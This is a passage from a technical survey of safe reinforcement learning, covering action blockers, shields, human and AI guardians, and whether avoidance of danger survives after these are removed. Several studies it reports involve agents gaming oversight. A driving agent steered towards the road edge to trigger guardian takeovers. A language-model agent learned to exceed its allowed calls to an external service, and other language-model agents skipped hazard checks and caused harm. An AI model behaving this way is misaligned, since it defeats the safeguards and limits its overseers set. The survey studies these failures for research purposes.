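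Without the blocker, a catastrophe is no more likely than it was with the blocker on in episodes where the policy never proposes a forbidden action. The other episodes add at most ε to the risk, even if every one ends in catastrophe. The remaining terms limit the risk with the blocker on, which starts at the backup's own risk and grows by at most σ + η per step. With discounting, the steps add up to at most 1/(1 − γ).

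Making the policy safe may reduce its reward, because the best policy might take actions that the blocker would veto. The theorem limits this loss to 2P/(1 − γ) + ε, where P is the probability that the best policy would trigger a veto. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and P at 1%, the first term is 2 points out of a possible 100.

### How much the theorem guarantees

The safety bound's requirements are hard to meet in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. To keep ε from adding more than 1% to the risk, the policy's return must be within 0.01 points of the best possible, and no deep learning algorithm can guarantee that.

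The threshold, η, matters even more, because the theorem multiplies it by 100. In one experiment, Wagener and colleagues set η to 0.08, which adds 8 to the bound. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out at that setting. A tighter expression in the proof still allows a risk of at least 89%. The theorem therefore explains why the method should work, but not how well it worked in that experiment.

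In that experiment, a simulated robot earned reward for quickly following a circle of radius 5, but had to stay within 2.5 of the centre line. Wagener and colleagues trained ten agents for each version of SAILR. All three versions had fewer violations during training than the comparison methods, which had no backup policy. They were also safer and earned more reward when run without the blocker.

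In their other task, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body between two heights. Agents trained under a blocker that planned 16 steps ahead were consistently safe after it was removed. A simpler blocker checked only whether the next step would break the height limits. It allowed no violations in training, but its agents were consistently unsafe without it.

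Wagener and colleagues suspect that the simpler blocker sometimes left the agent with no allowed action, and they use a small example to show why that would be a problem. An agent can earn 1 point by moving to a state where the blocker vetoes every action, or earn nothing by going elsewhere. If the veto penalty is −1 but arrives one step later, it is discounted to −0.99, so the move is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the agent makes it. Without the blocker, the same move ends in catastrophe.

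A larger penalty fixes this example but can fail if the route is longer. If the veto comes 100 steps after the reward, discounting shrinks a penalty of −2 to about −0.73, so the trip is still worth 0.27. In the half-cheetah experiments, larger penalties made the agents safer once the blocker was removed, but the agents earned somewhat less reward. With the blocker that planned ahead, any penalty above zero was enough.

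### Charging for what would have happened

SAILR treats all vetoes alike. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, instead measure how much worse things would have become if the blocker had let the action through. Their method, S-3PO, trains a robot behind a safety filter. A simulator f predicts the next state for both the proposed command and the filter's correction, and a safety index φ rates the danger in each predicted state, rising as the robot gets closer to an obstacle or approaches it faster. The difference is the "imaginary cost":

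Δφ = φ(f(s, a)) − φ(f(s, a*)),

where a is the proposed command and a* the corrected one.

The imaginary cost can differ a lot from the size of the correction. Suppose a filter turns a vehicle's heading by 5 degrees to avoid a wall. Within a tenth of a second, the uncorrected heading would take the vehicle about 1 centimetre closer to the wall at 1 metre per second, and about 9 centimetres closer at 10 metres per second. A penalty on the correction is the same at both speeds, but the imaginary cost is higher at the higher speed. When Sun and colleagues compared the two costs in one environment, the imaginary cost led to fewer violations.

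S-3PO also doesn't require choosing a penalty weight. It maximises reward subject to the constraint that the expected worst imaginary cost in an episode must not exceed zero. It tracks the worst cost by adding up each increase over the previous highest cost. If the costs in an episode are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the increases are 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which sum to 0.5. The algorithm then changes the policy in small steps that should raise the reward without breaking the constraint. If no such step exists, early in training it gives priority to lowering the cost, and later it also requires the reward to improve.

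Sun and colleagues prove that if a path has no imaginary cost under the filter, the robot would take the same path without the filter, and that this path is safe. Gadipudi and colleagues' result about policies that need no corrections rests on the same idea. But the training algorithm controls only the average worst cost, and Sun and colleagues leave the step from this average to individual paths for future work. If the average were exactly zero, the proof would cover every path, because the imaginary cost is never negative. In practice the average will only be close to zero, and an average of 0.001 could mean that one episode in 1,000 has a cost of 1.

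The table gives the average cost per episode without a filter, over two training runs. Cost measures how far the robot strays into forbidden circles in the hazard environments and counts contacts with obstacles in the pillar environments, so costs are comparable within a row but not between the two types of environment. The agent in the first column trained without a filter, using a method called SCPO, and learned from real violations. The agent in the second column trained behind a silent filter.

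| Environment | Trained without a filter | Silent filter | S-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 1 hazard | 0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| Point robot, 4 hazards | 0.052 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.171 |
| Point robot, 1 pillar | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Point robot, 4 pillars | 0.006 | 0.120 | 0.011 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 0.259 | 0.691 | 0.015 |
| Three-link swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.392 | 0.260 | 0.031 |
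| Four-legged robot, 1 hazard | 0.238 | 0.383 | 0 |
| Two-legged walker, 1 hazard | 0.142 | 0.354 | 0.344 |

S-3PO did better than the agent trained without a filter in six of the nine environments, and had no violations in four. This is a good result for a method meant to learn without real violations. But Sun and colleagues ran each test for only 10,000 steps, or about ten full-length episodes, so a policy with a zero in the table could still commit a violation once every hundred episodes.

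The silently filtered agents also had zero cost without the filter in two environments, although it had corrected them on 27% and 32% of steps in training. Either many of those corrections were unnecessary, or the agents must have taken safer routes without the filter than the actions they proposed in training suggested. S-3PO lowered the share of corrected steps to 3% and 0.6% in the same environments.

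### Driving with a guardian

A person or an expert program may be able to take over from a learner without a formula that defines danger. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a driving simulator, with an already trained driving policy as the guardian. The guardian took over whenever the learner proposed an action that the guardian itself would have been very unlikely to choose. The method (EGPO) lowered the estimated value of the learner's actions in those situations and raised the estimated value of the guardian's.

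It also limited the number of takeovers. Without this limit, the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, because the guardian would then take over and earn a high reward on its behalf. When the guardian was absent, the agent drove off the road every time. This is worse than the tie at the fork, where a silent veto made the shortcut worth as much as the road. Here the guardian drove better than the agent, so triggering a takeover earned more reward than driving properly.

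Peng and colleagues trained five agents per method on 100 road layouts, then tested them without a guardian on 50 others. Each collision with a vehicle or obstacle carried a 1-point penalty.

| Training method | Cost per test episode | Episodes that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 0.56 | 85% |
| EGPO without the limit on takeovers | 1.00 | 0% |
| The guardian itself | 1.26 | 86% |
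| Soft actor-critic with a safety constraint | 2.21 | 65% |
| Soft actor-critic with a collision penalty | 8.68 | 68% |
| Offline learning from the guardian's recorded driving | 0.24 | 72% |
| Copying the guardian's recorded driving | 0.13 | 57% |

The EGPO agents reached their destination about as often as the guardian and had less than half as many collisions. They were much safer than agents that had learned by trial and error. Agents that copied recordings had even fewer collisions, but they often failed to arrive and drove at about 15 kilometres per hour, compared with 28 for EGPO.

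Even so, a cost of 0.56 means roughly one collision for every two trips. If a collision is a catastrophe, these agents were not safe on their own. This may be partly because the limit let the guardian take over for an average of 20 steps per episode, so an agent that stayed below 20 had no further incentive from the limit to drive without help. In SAILR and S-3PO, by contrast, the best policy triggers no vetoes. Peng and colleagues also prove a bound on risk, but it covers only training, when the guardian is present.

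In a small trial on a single map, a person served as the guardian. After 15,000 training steps, the agent reached its destination in 90% of test episodes, with an average safety cost of 0.12. An agent trained with a safety constraint but no guardian did slightly better, at 94% and 0.06, but needed 185,000 steps. The guardian's main benefit was again safety during training, when the supervised agent's total safety cost was 6, compared with about 450 for the other agent.

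*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) developed the human version further and removed the reward. The agent learns only from when the person takes over and what the person does then. For each takeover, it receives a penalty of 1 minus the cosine similarity between its action and the person's. The penalty is 0 if the actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposites, such as accelerating and braking.

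The agent receives this penalty only at the first step of each takeover. People react late, so by the time they take over, the agent may already be correcting its mistake. A fixed penalty would punish the agent for that correction, whereas the cosine penalty is small if the agent's action is similar to the person's. In Li and colleagues' tests, a fixed penalty gave worse results.

The cosine cost doesn't measure the size of an action, though, so it is zero when the agent accelerates at full power and the person accelerates gently in the same direction. The agent can still learn the difference from the method's other training signal, which gives the person's action a higher value than the agent's. Li and colleagues report that their agents drove more safely in unfamiliar traffic than agents trained by reinforcement learning or imitation alone.

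### Alternating imitation with safety corrections

A policy can also learn directly from a filter's corrections, as in Gadipudi and colleagues' work on teams of robots. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, published in October 2026, addresses the conflict between safety and performance when a policy learns both at once. Its policy learns to race a simulated car by copying an expert controller that is fast but leaves the track or spins in 31 of 120 episodes.

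The usual approach adds a safety penalty to the imitation error and minimises the sum. The penalty for a slightly unsafe action is close to zero, so the policy settles a little outside the safe range, where the pull towards the expert balances the pull towards safety. The new method handles the two goals in separate updates. After one update towards the expert's actions, it makes several that move the policy's actions towards the filter's corrected versions, recalculating the corrections each time.

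Several updates are necessary because all situations share the same network weights, so an update that reduces the steering in one bend may increase it in another. The paper proves that if each update moves the actions mostly in the right direction, their distance from the safe range shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. With a factor of 0.8, for example, at most 17% of the distance would remain after eight updates. This result covers only the situations in the training data.

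The researchers then tested the policies without a filter.

| Training | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 55 of 360 | 5.144 |
| Copying the filtered expert | 24 of 360 | 5.189 |
| Combined penalty, at its best weight | 21 of 360 | 5.136 |
| Alternating, corrections held fixed in each round | 44 of 720 | 5.142 |
| Alternating, corrections recalculated | 7 of 720 | 5.139 |

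The alternating method reduced violations from 15% of episodes to 1% without slowing the car. Four of the six training runs had no violations in 120 episodes, and the other two had five and two. The expert with its filter still on had none, with a lap time of 5.219 seconds.

The theorem doesn't explain this success, because racing didn't meet its conditions. The filter corrected only about 7% of the actions, and around 90% of the change from each round of safety updates fell on actions that needed no correction. The improvement seems to have come from the training data. A safer policy visits different parts of the track, and the expert then demonstrates what to do there. A new policy trained by plain imitation on data from an alternating run had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 for one trained on data from a plain imitation run.

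This fits the earlier evidence that filtered agents lack practice in important situations. It also means the method's safety depends on which situations come up in training. The paper recommends keeping a filter as a fallback.

### When the blocker misjudges the danger

An agent that never carries out a forbidden action needs another source of information about what the action would have done. The methods differ in which source they use.

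| Method | Information about the blocked action | Reach of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| SAILR | Estimated risk if the backup takes over one step later | Policy without the blocker |
| S-3PO | Simulated next state, rated by a safety index | Paths with no imaginary cost |
| EGPO | How likely the guardian would be to choose the action | Training only |
| Li and colleagues | A person's decision to take over, and what the person does | None |
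| Alternating updates | Nearest action that the filter can certify as safe | Situations in the training data |

For SAILR, Wagener and colleagues calculate how much errors in the risk estimates can raise the bound on risk. If every estimate is within δ of a set of consistent estimates, σ can rise by as much as (1 + γ)δ, which the theorem then divides by 1 − γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the estimates can therefore add about 0.2 to the bound, or about 20 percentage points of risk.

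In another test, the blocker used a model of the circling robot with half the robot's real weight. At top speed, the real robot needed a distance of about 2 to stop, but the model predicted about 1. When the blocker counted only actual violations, this error caused a growing number of violations in training, and the agent's safety and reward without the blocker also got worse. Counting near approaches as partial violations made up for much of the error, because the blocker then stepped in earlier.

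S-3PO has no similar allowance for error. Its guarantee assumes that the simulator is exact, that the robot can always produce the acceleration and turning the filter requires, and that at most one obstacle is dangerous at a time. The two-legged walker may have violated the assumption about movement. Its average cost was 0.34 without the filter and still 0.27 with it, so the filter was failing during training, and the imaginary costs came from that filter.

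EGPO's results depend on the quality of the guardian. When Peng and colleagues repeated their experiment with guardians that reached the destination in only 60% and 30% of episodes, training became more dangerous and the resulting agents earned less reward. They also replaced the guardian's judgement with fixed rules about the distance to other vehicles and the edge of the road. Agents trained this way had a test cost of 0.91 instead of 0.56, probably because the rules didn't cover every dangerous situation.

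All of these methods teach the agent to satisfy its blocker, so the agent may also learn the blocker's mistakes. If a blocker places a cliff edge half a metre too far out, a policy can drive over the real edge without being corrected. Such a policy is unsafe with or without the blocker.

One part of SAILR's proof holds up even if the risk estimates are wrong. For any blocker that leaves allowed actions unchanged, and over any number of steps,

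P(catastrophe without the blocker) ≤ P(catastrophe with the blocker) + P(at least one veto).

Researchers can estimate an upper limit on a frozen policy's risk without the blocker by testing it with the blocker on. They add the share of episodes with a catastrophe to the share of other episodes with at least one veto. If 1,000 test episodes include two with a catastrophe and five others with a veto, the risk per episode without the blocker is at most about 0.7%, apart from sampling error. This limit applies only to similar starting points and surroundings, and to a policy that can't detect whether the blocker is on. It is uninformative for an agent that triggers vetoes in most episodes, even if those vetoes are false alarms.

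## Is it better to withdraw the blocker gradually?

If an agent still triggers vetoes late in training, its designers know little about what it will do without the blocker. They could withdraw the blocker while the agent is still learning, so that it can learn from real consequences what it didn't learn from the vetoes. Carr and colleagues compared doing this gradually with doing it suddenly. Agents that lost their blocker gradually committed about 70 times fewer violations during training and 100 times fewer afterwards. They still committed a few, which would be unacceptable if each violation were a true catastrophe.

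### Sudden and gradual removal in six grid worlds

The agents could observe only part of their surroundings. In one world, Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each move will take it. It observes only whether it is on a trap or at the exit. The blocker was a shield, an action mask that removed any action that might make a forbidden state or a dead end unavoidable.

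The agents learned with REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm that updates the agent after an episode ends, making the actions in it more or less likely depending on the return. They trained behind the shield for 1,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues then either switched the shield off or applied it with a probability p that fell from 1 to 0. Whenever the shield didn't apply, the agent could take a forbidden action. In Obstacle, it lost 1,000 points for stepping on a trap. Two of the other worlds had no explicit penalty, so an agent that committed a violation only lost its chance of earning 10 points at the goal.

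The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six worlds.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

The first 1,000 episodes, when violations were impossible, account for only part of the benefit of sudden removal. Even if the agents without a shield had committed a violation in every one of their first 1,000 episodes, they would have committed 2,153 in the other 4,000, which is more than the 1,867 committed with sudden removal.

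### Why fading worked, and what it cost

While the blocker is always on, forbidden actions don't contribute to the gradient. Once it is on only some of the time, the agent sometimes takes a forbidden action, and the penalty lowers that action's score. Suppose an agent would step on a trap in 30% of episodes without the blocker. If the blocker is on in 95% of episodes, the agent steps on a trap in only 1.5% of all episodes. If it learns from those few mistakes, it will step on a trap in fewer than 30% of episodes once the blocker is removed.

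This explains why violations are rare at first, but not why the total is so low. If the agent learned only from violations, and learned equally from each, it would need the same number under either schedule, and withdrawing the blocker gradually would only spread them over more time.

Part of the answer may be that an agent learns more from a rare violation than from a common one. The agents also estimated their expected return, and REINFORCE can learn from the difference between the actual and expected return. Suppose the reward is 1,000 for reaching the exit and -1,000 for falling into a trap. If half of all episodes end in a trap, the expected return is 0, and a violation is 1,000 worse than expected. If one episode in 100 ends in a trap, the expected return is 980, and a violation is 1,980 worse than expected. This roughly doubles the effect of each violation, far less than a factor of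 70.

Extra practice under the shield probably helped too. While p is high, the agent keeps reaching the goal, which raises the scores of the safe actions it uses and makes all others less likely. The gradual group got more of this practice than the sudden group. Carr and colleagues didn't test agents that lost the shield suddenly at, say, episode 3,000, so some of the advantage may come from longer shielded training rather than the fading itself. They also don't report how fast p fell, so it's unclear how many unprotected decisions the agents made during the period with 27 violations. The 5 violations after learning are better evidence of what the agents had learned.

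A model-free agent also learns from the violations during a fade, and it needs at least one to learn about each new kind of hazard. If a fade produces no violations, it has tested the agent, but the agent has learned nothing new about the catastrophe. If even one catastrophe is unacceptable, the only acceptable option in the table is to keep the shield on.

### Why sudden removal beat never shielding

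Agents whose shield was removed suddenly ended up with half as many violations as agents that had never had a shield. In the Snake experiments of *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, however, agents trained with a shield did worse without it than agents that had never had one.

The Snake agents had stopped learning when the researchers tested them without a shield, but the grid-world agents trained for another 4,000 episodes after sudden removal. Their 502 violations therefore reflect both the 1,000 shielded episodes and the long unshielded training that followed, so the count doesn't isolate what the agents learned under the shield.

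Rewards were also more frequent in Snake, where every apple earned points. In the grid worlds, the main reward comes at the end, and an untrained agent rarely gets that far. In Evade, where the agent must reach a door while avoiding a faster robot, random moves succeed about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. In Obstacle, a random agent crashes after about 12 steps without a shield, while a shielded one reaches the exit after about 47. The shield therefore helps an untrained agent succeed early on, and once the agent has learned the way to the exit, it spends less time among traps.

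The difficulty of the task seems to matter. When Carr and colleagues let the agents observe everything, REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in all six worlds, even without a shield. The Snake agents could see the whole board, so they needed a protected start less.

The algorithm may also have contributed. The Snake agents used deep Q-learning, where overestimating the value of a single corridor can cause a collision. REINFORCE, by contrast, usually makes forbidden actions less likely as the agent comes to prefer a safe one. Carr and colleagues also removed shields from deep Q-learning agents, but they published reward curves for those runs and no violation counts. The explanation about rewards has the most support of the three, because an earlier experiment found a similar contrast between two games.

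### Rescues that become harsher

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the blocker won't be available once training ends. Motion-capture equipment that prevents collisions, for example, works only in the laboratory. The blocker in the paper is an automatic teacher that rescues a student agent whenever the student gets too close to danger. The teacher has several kinds of rescue and switches from one to the next once the student scores high enough and needs few enough rescues.

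The student must also keep its rescues below a limit. If the average number of rescues plus failures per episode is no higher than the failure rate the designers tolerate, the policy also meets that rate without the teacher. This follows by the same reasoning as SAILR's inequality for frozen policies.

One test used Frozen Lake, a ten-by-ten map on which the student must reach a goal without falling into the water. One move in five slips sideways. A soft reset puts the student back where it was one step earlier, and a hard reset sends it back to the start. After training, Turchetta and colleagues stopped updating the students' policies and ran them without a teacher.

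| Teacher's rescues | Success without the teacher | Failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 3,076 |
| Soft resets one square from the water | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft resets two squares from the water | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard resets only | 0% | 0 |
| Soft resets, then hard resets | 96.0% | 0 |

The best teachers started with soft resets and switched to hard ones once the students had learned to reach the goal. Students given only soft resets found the goal but then stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes that would have ended a real episode. When all the resets were hard, students never explored far enough to reach the goal.

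This is a different kind of gradual withdrawal, in which the teacher's rescues become more like real failures but the teacher never becomes less likely to step in. If the teacher is reliable, students can therefore learn that mistakes have bad consequences without causing a real failure.

In the second game, Lunar Lander, the student had to land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground that it couldn't sense. The teacher first kept the spacecraft inside a narrow funnel above the pad and later allowed a wider one. These students failed an average of 1.6 times in training, compared with 1,229 times for students without a teacher. In the final test, though, they failed in 10.5% of episodes, slightly more than the 7.9% for students trained without a teacher. Students that trained in only one funnel failed in 17.6% of episodes after the wide funnel and 30.0% after the narrow one.

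These results fit the explanation based on rewards. Frozen Lake gives a reward only at the goal, and its students did better than those that had never had a teacher, even when their soft reset was removed suddenly and they learned no further. Lunar Lander also rewards progress towards the pad, and its students did worse with a single funnel than with no teacher. The games differ in other ways too, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

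The zeros in the Frozen Lake table don't count any failures from the search for a good sequence of rescues. In that search, the teacher first trained 30 other students and scored each by running its finished policy in the original environment, where nobody could rescue it, so any failures were real. Turchetta and colleagues describe a protected evaluation that would avoid such failures, but their experiments didn't use it for the final scores.

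They also suggest training the teacher in simulation and then using it with physical agents. In Lunar Lander, a sequence tuned on one type of student worked for students with noisy sensors. These students succeeded in 86.7% of test episodes, compared with 85.5% for similar students without a teacher.

### Letting performance set the pace

Later systems also relax the blocker in response to the agent's performance. Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, did this with a physical race car one-tenth of normal size. Their filter takes over when the angle between the car's heading and a reference line gets too large. Each completed lap increases the permitted angle by a fixed amount, and each departure from the track reduces it by the same amount.

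Leaving the track isn't a catastrophe here, because a run-off area lies between the track and the barriers. The agent can therefore make real mistakes without causing a catastrophe, and it is penalized for these mistakes and for triggering the filter. But the rule is lenient, since an agent that leaves the track five times for every six laps it completes would still gain more freedom over time.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, trained a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway. A cost rises as the gap to other vehicles shrinks, and a teacher policy takes over for the rest of the episode once the cost exceeds a threshold τ. After each round of training, the threshold changes according to

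τ ← τ + κ(r* − r̂), kept between 0 and a fixed maximum,

where r̂ is the share of recent steps on which the teacher was driving, r* is a reference share, and κ sets the speed of the change. With κ at 0.5, r* at 0.05 and r̂ at 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.02, and the student can get a little closer to other vehicles before the teacher takes over.

In medium traffic, the resulting policy crashed in about 1% of test episodes, compared with 6% when Huang and colleagues replaced the moving threshold with a fixed setting. When they tested it among vehicles following recorded movements from US Highway 101, the crash rate was 9%.

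The rule can also keep raising the threshold when the student isn't getting safer. A higher threshold makes the teacher intervene less, even if the student drives exactly as before. That lowers r̂, which raises the threshold again. Counting how often the student exceeds the original threshold would avoid this problem.

### The same schedule with different learning rules

Even a good schedule may not be enough. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to walk while a separate recovery policy took over whenever the robot's height or tilt left a safe region. The region grew during training, so the robot gradually had to handle more situations by itself. For Ant, a four-legged robot, steady growth earned more reward than logarithmic growth, stepwise growth or a region of constant size.

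Daneshmand and colleagues then froze the policies and switched off the recovery policy. In the evaluation, Ant fell 90 times after training with their full method and 460 times after training with the next-best variant, which used the same schedule. An agent trained without a recovery policy fell 939 times. The full method also trains the robot to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries. This gives the robot some of the practice near failure that a blocker would otherwise prevent.

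Training the recovery policy also causes falls. During training, Ant fell about 43 times less often than an agent without a recovery policy, but only two times less often when falls from training the recovery policy are included. Another robot, the four-legged Go1, still needed the recovery policy on about 5% of steps at the end of training and earned less reward without it. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the recovery policy on permanently.

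## Does learned avoidance survive further learning?

Many of the policies in these tests had stopped learning before the researchers removed the blocker. An agent that keeps learning can lose its avoidance in two ways. It can forget if it no longer meets the danger while its network keeps changing for other reasons, which can happen even with the blocker running and every penalty in place. Once the penalties stop, it can also unlearn the avoidance by meeting the danger again without being penalized.

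### Forgetting in Pong

Saunders and colleagues found forgetting in Pong. Even after mastering the game behind the blocker, their agent occasionally tried to enter the forbidden zone. The agent sampled its actions from its learned probabilities, so these attempts might have been due to chance. To test this, the researchers made the agent always take its most probable action. They also tried freezing the network by setting the learning rate to zero.

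| Choice of action | Learning | Attempts per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Most probable | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Sampled | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable | Off | 0 (0) |

While learning, the deterministic agent made an attempt about every 13 episodes, more than six times as often as the agent that sampled its actions. If unlucky draws were the main cause, it should have made fewer. Only freezing the network brought the rate down. Unlucky draws played some part, since the sampling agent still made an attempt about every 333 episodes once frozen, a quarter of its earlier rate.

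Saunders and colleagues don't explain why the deterministic agent did worst. Perhaps once a forbidden action becomes its top choice, it proposes that action every time until an update corrects it, whereas an agent that samples would often pick something else.

The researchers also tracked the probability that the ordinary agent's network assigned to a catastrophic action. Long after the agent had mastered Pong, this probability kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3. A short test while the probability was low would therefore make the agent look much safer than it was.

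Such lapses can continue when nothing stops them. HIRL's comparison agent received only penalties once its human overseer stopped blocking. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent with no oversight, which caused more than ten thousand in each game, but its catastrophe rate seemed to level off above zero in all three games. The penalty was larger than the best score the agents achieved by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 points in Road Runner. The agent kept causing catastrophes in those two games even though it could never gain enough points from one to make up for the penalty.

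Forgetting is a well-supported explanation only for Pong. In Space Invaders, the algorithm clipped every reward to 1 or −1, so no penalty could outweigh a whole game's points. In Road Runner, the agent sometimes got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly. Even in Pong, the evidence for forgetting comes from the blocked agent's attempts at catastrophe, not from the comparison agent.

### How success removes the examples

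As the agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone in Pong, its catastrophic proposals fell from about 1 in 166 observations to about 1 in 100,000. The agent's algorithm, A3C, updated the network after every 20 steps and didn't reuse old experience. The share of updates that included a vetoed proposal would therefore have fallen from roughly one in eight to one in 5,000.

Between penalties, thousands of updates adjust the same network weights to win more points, and nothing in those updates stops the agent from drifting back towards the forbidden zone. Eventually the agent proposes a catastrophic action again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it, so examples of penalised actions become rare again.

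Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had described this cycle a year earlier in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). The title refers to Sisyphus, who was condemned in Greek myth to push the same boulder uphill forever. They point out that an agent with a separate table entry for each state doesn't forget in this way. A neural network has no such entries. With a table, the stored value of −5 for the shortcut at the fork would stay at −5 until the agent tried the shortcut again.

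Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the problem. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher she stands, but falls off if she goes too far. The best policy is to climb until the edge is near and then step back. A deep Q-learning agent soon learned to avoid falling, but with more training it ended up always climbing. Once falls were rare in its data, the main pattern left was that standing higher earns more reward. They argue that a bigger penalty doesn't solve this, because it has no effect once falls drop out of the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the agent trains.

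An experiment on language models gives cleaner evidence that missing examples cause forgetting. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied a training method that compares several answers to the same question. If all the answers are correct, the model learns nothing from that question, so the questions it has mastered drop out of training. They collected successful answers from such a run and trained two fresh copies of the starting model to imitate them, one with the answers in their original order and the other with the answers shuffled.

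Both copies trained on the same answers, but the one that saw them in order forgot more in all six comparisons than the one that saw them shuffled. In one coding test, its success rate on each problem ended an average of 12.4 percentage points below its previous best, compared with 4.3 points for the other copy. The comparisons measured reasoning skills, not safety, but the same could happen to any skill whose examples become rare once the agent has learned it.

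Missing examples may not be the whole explanation, because deep learning can change a policy more abruptly than most people expect. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) that a single update typically changed a deep Q-learning agent's preferred action in about 10% of states. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's play was arguably perfect, an update still changed it in about 5%. The changes continued when the researchers held the training data constant, so changes in the agent's experience can't be the main cause. An update could change an agent's preference for a safe action in the same way.

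Schaul and colleagues studied agents that estimate values, whereas HIRL's Pong agent learned action probabilities directly, so their figures may not apply to it. If similar noise did contribute to the swings in Pong, restoring the missing examples would only partly solve the problem.

### Unlearning at the fork

At the fork, the shortcut pays 10 and causes a catastrophe, while the road pays 6. Suppose an agent has learned from penalties to value the shortcut at −5. The designers then remove the blocker and its penalty but let the agent keep learning, with a step size of 0.1. Each try moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 10, so after n tries

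Q = 10 − 15 × 0.9ⁿ.

The estimate is −3.5 after one try, 1.1 after five and 5.8 after twelve. After thirteen tries, each of which is a real catastrophe, it reaches 6.2, and the agent prefers the shortcut from then on.

An agent that always takes the option with the higher estimate would never try the shortcut, but learning agents usually explore. If this one chooses at random in 2% of episodes, it takes the shortcut in 1% of all episodes, so 13 tries take about 1,300 episodes. Until then, 99% of episodes are safe, but afterwards the agent prefers the shortcut and 99% of episodes end in catastrophe.

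If the reward reflects the harm, each catastrophe strengthens the avoidance. Suppose the shortcut gives −100 instead of 10. The first try lowers the estimate from −5 to −14.5, and the second lowers it to about −23. However, an agent that still explores in 2% of episodes will keep causing a catastrophe in 1% of all episodes, no matter how low the estimate falls.

Recording only part of the harm may not be enough to preserve the avoidance. If the environment deducts 3 points for the catastrophe, the shortcut is still worth 7, and the agent comes to prefer it to the road after 24 tries instead of 13. The agent keeps preferring the road only if the deduction is larger than 4, the difference between the two rewards.

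*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) derives the same threshold for agents in general and shows how quickly a language-model agent can learn a forbidden shortcut. In one task, the agent could complete more work by calling an external service more often than its instructions allowed. Only a quarter of the training tasks let the agent gain by exceeding the limit. After 128 updates that rewarded only the work, the agent exceeded the limit in 97.9% of test attempts under the restricted allowance.

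In a separate comparison, training on the task reward alone raised profitable violations from 12.5% to 70.8%, while training with a penalty of 1 for any episode with a violation reduced them to zero. Adding the penalty after the agent had learned the shortcut only partly reversed the habit. None of these agents had first learned avoidance behind a blocker, so the results don't show how long an existing aversion would last.

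Occasional harm is harder to learn from. Suppose the shortcut gives −100 one time in ten and 10 otherwise, for an average of −1, compared with the road's 6. An agent whose estimate for the shortcut starts at −5 still has a 25% chance of getting through 13 tries without an accident, by which point it prefers the shortcut. The next accident would lower its estimate to between −4.4 and −1, so it would prefer the road again, and the cycle could repeat.

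Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, observed that language-model agents became less cautious even though the reward penalised harm. Some tasks had a hidden hazard, which the agent could discover by making a check that slightly reduced its reward. On one benchmark, a model caused harm in 31% of hazardous episodes before training and in 86% after standard reinforcement learning.

Most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation after the penalties were multiplied by 4 or 8. The training method rescales rewards within each group of attempts, which cancels most of the increase. If one attempt in a group of eight ends in disaster and the penalty is large, that attempt scores about −2.6 and the others about 0.4, even if the penalty is raised further. In groups without a disaster, the attempts that skipped the check score best. Dong and colleagues' own method, which gives extra weight to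 the worst attempts in each group, reduced harm to zero for this model but only from 34% to 28% for another.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy was to give the agent a second network that doesn't lose its dangerous examples. This "fear model", F, estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. It trains on two separate stores, one with the states that came just before past catastrophes and one with safe states. Half of its examples come from each store, however rarely the agent now meets danger. The main network then updates its value estimates towards

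r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40, so a state with a 25% estimated chance of a fall carried a penalty of 10. Standing at the very top earns only 1 per step. All the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

The fear model has to predict danger early enough for the agent to recover. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some fear models predicted danger only in the last five steps, which was too late, so Lipton and colleagues labelled the last 20 steps before a failure as dangerous. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, λ was only 0.5. The agent with the fear model scored more points than the one without but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it was accepting deaths to score more points, as the agent at the fork would if the deduction were below 4.

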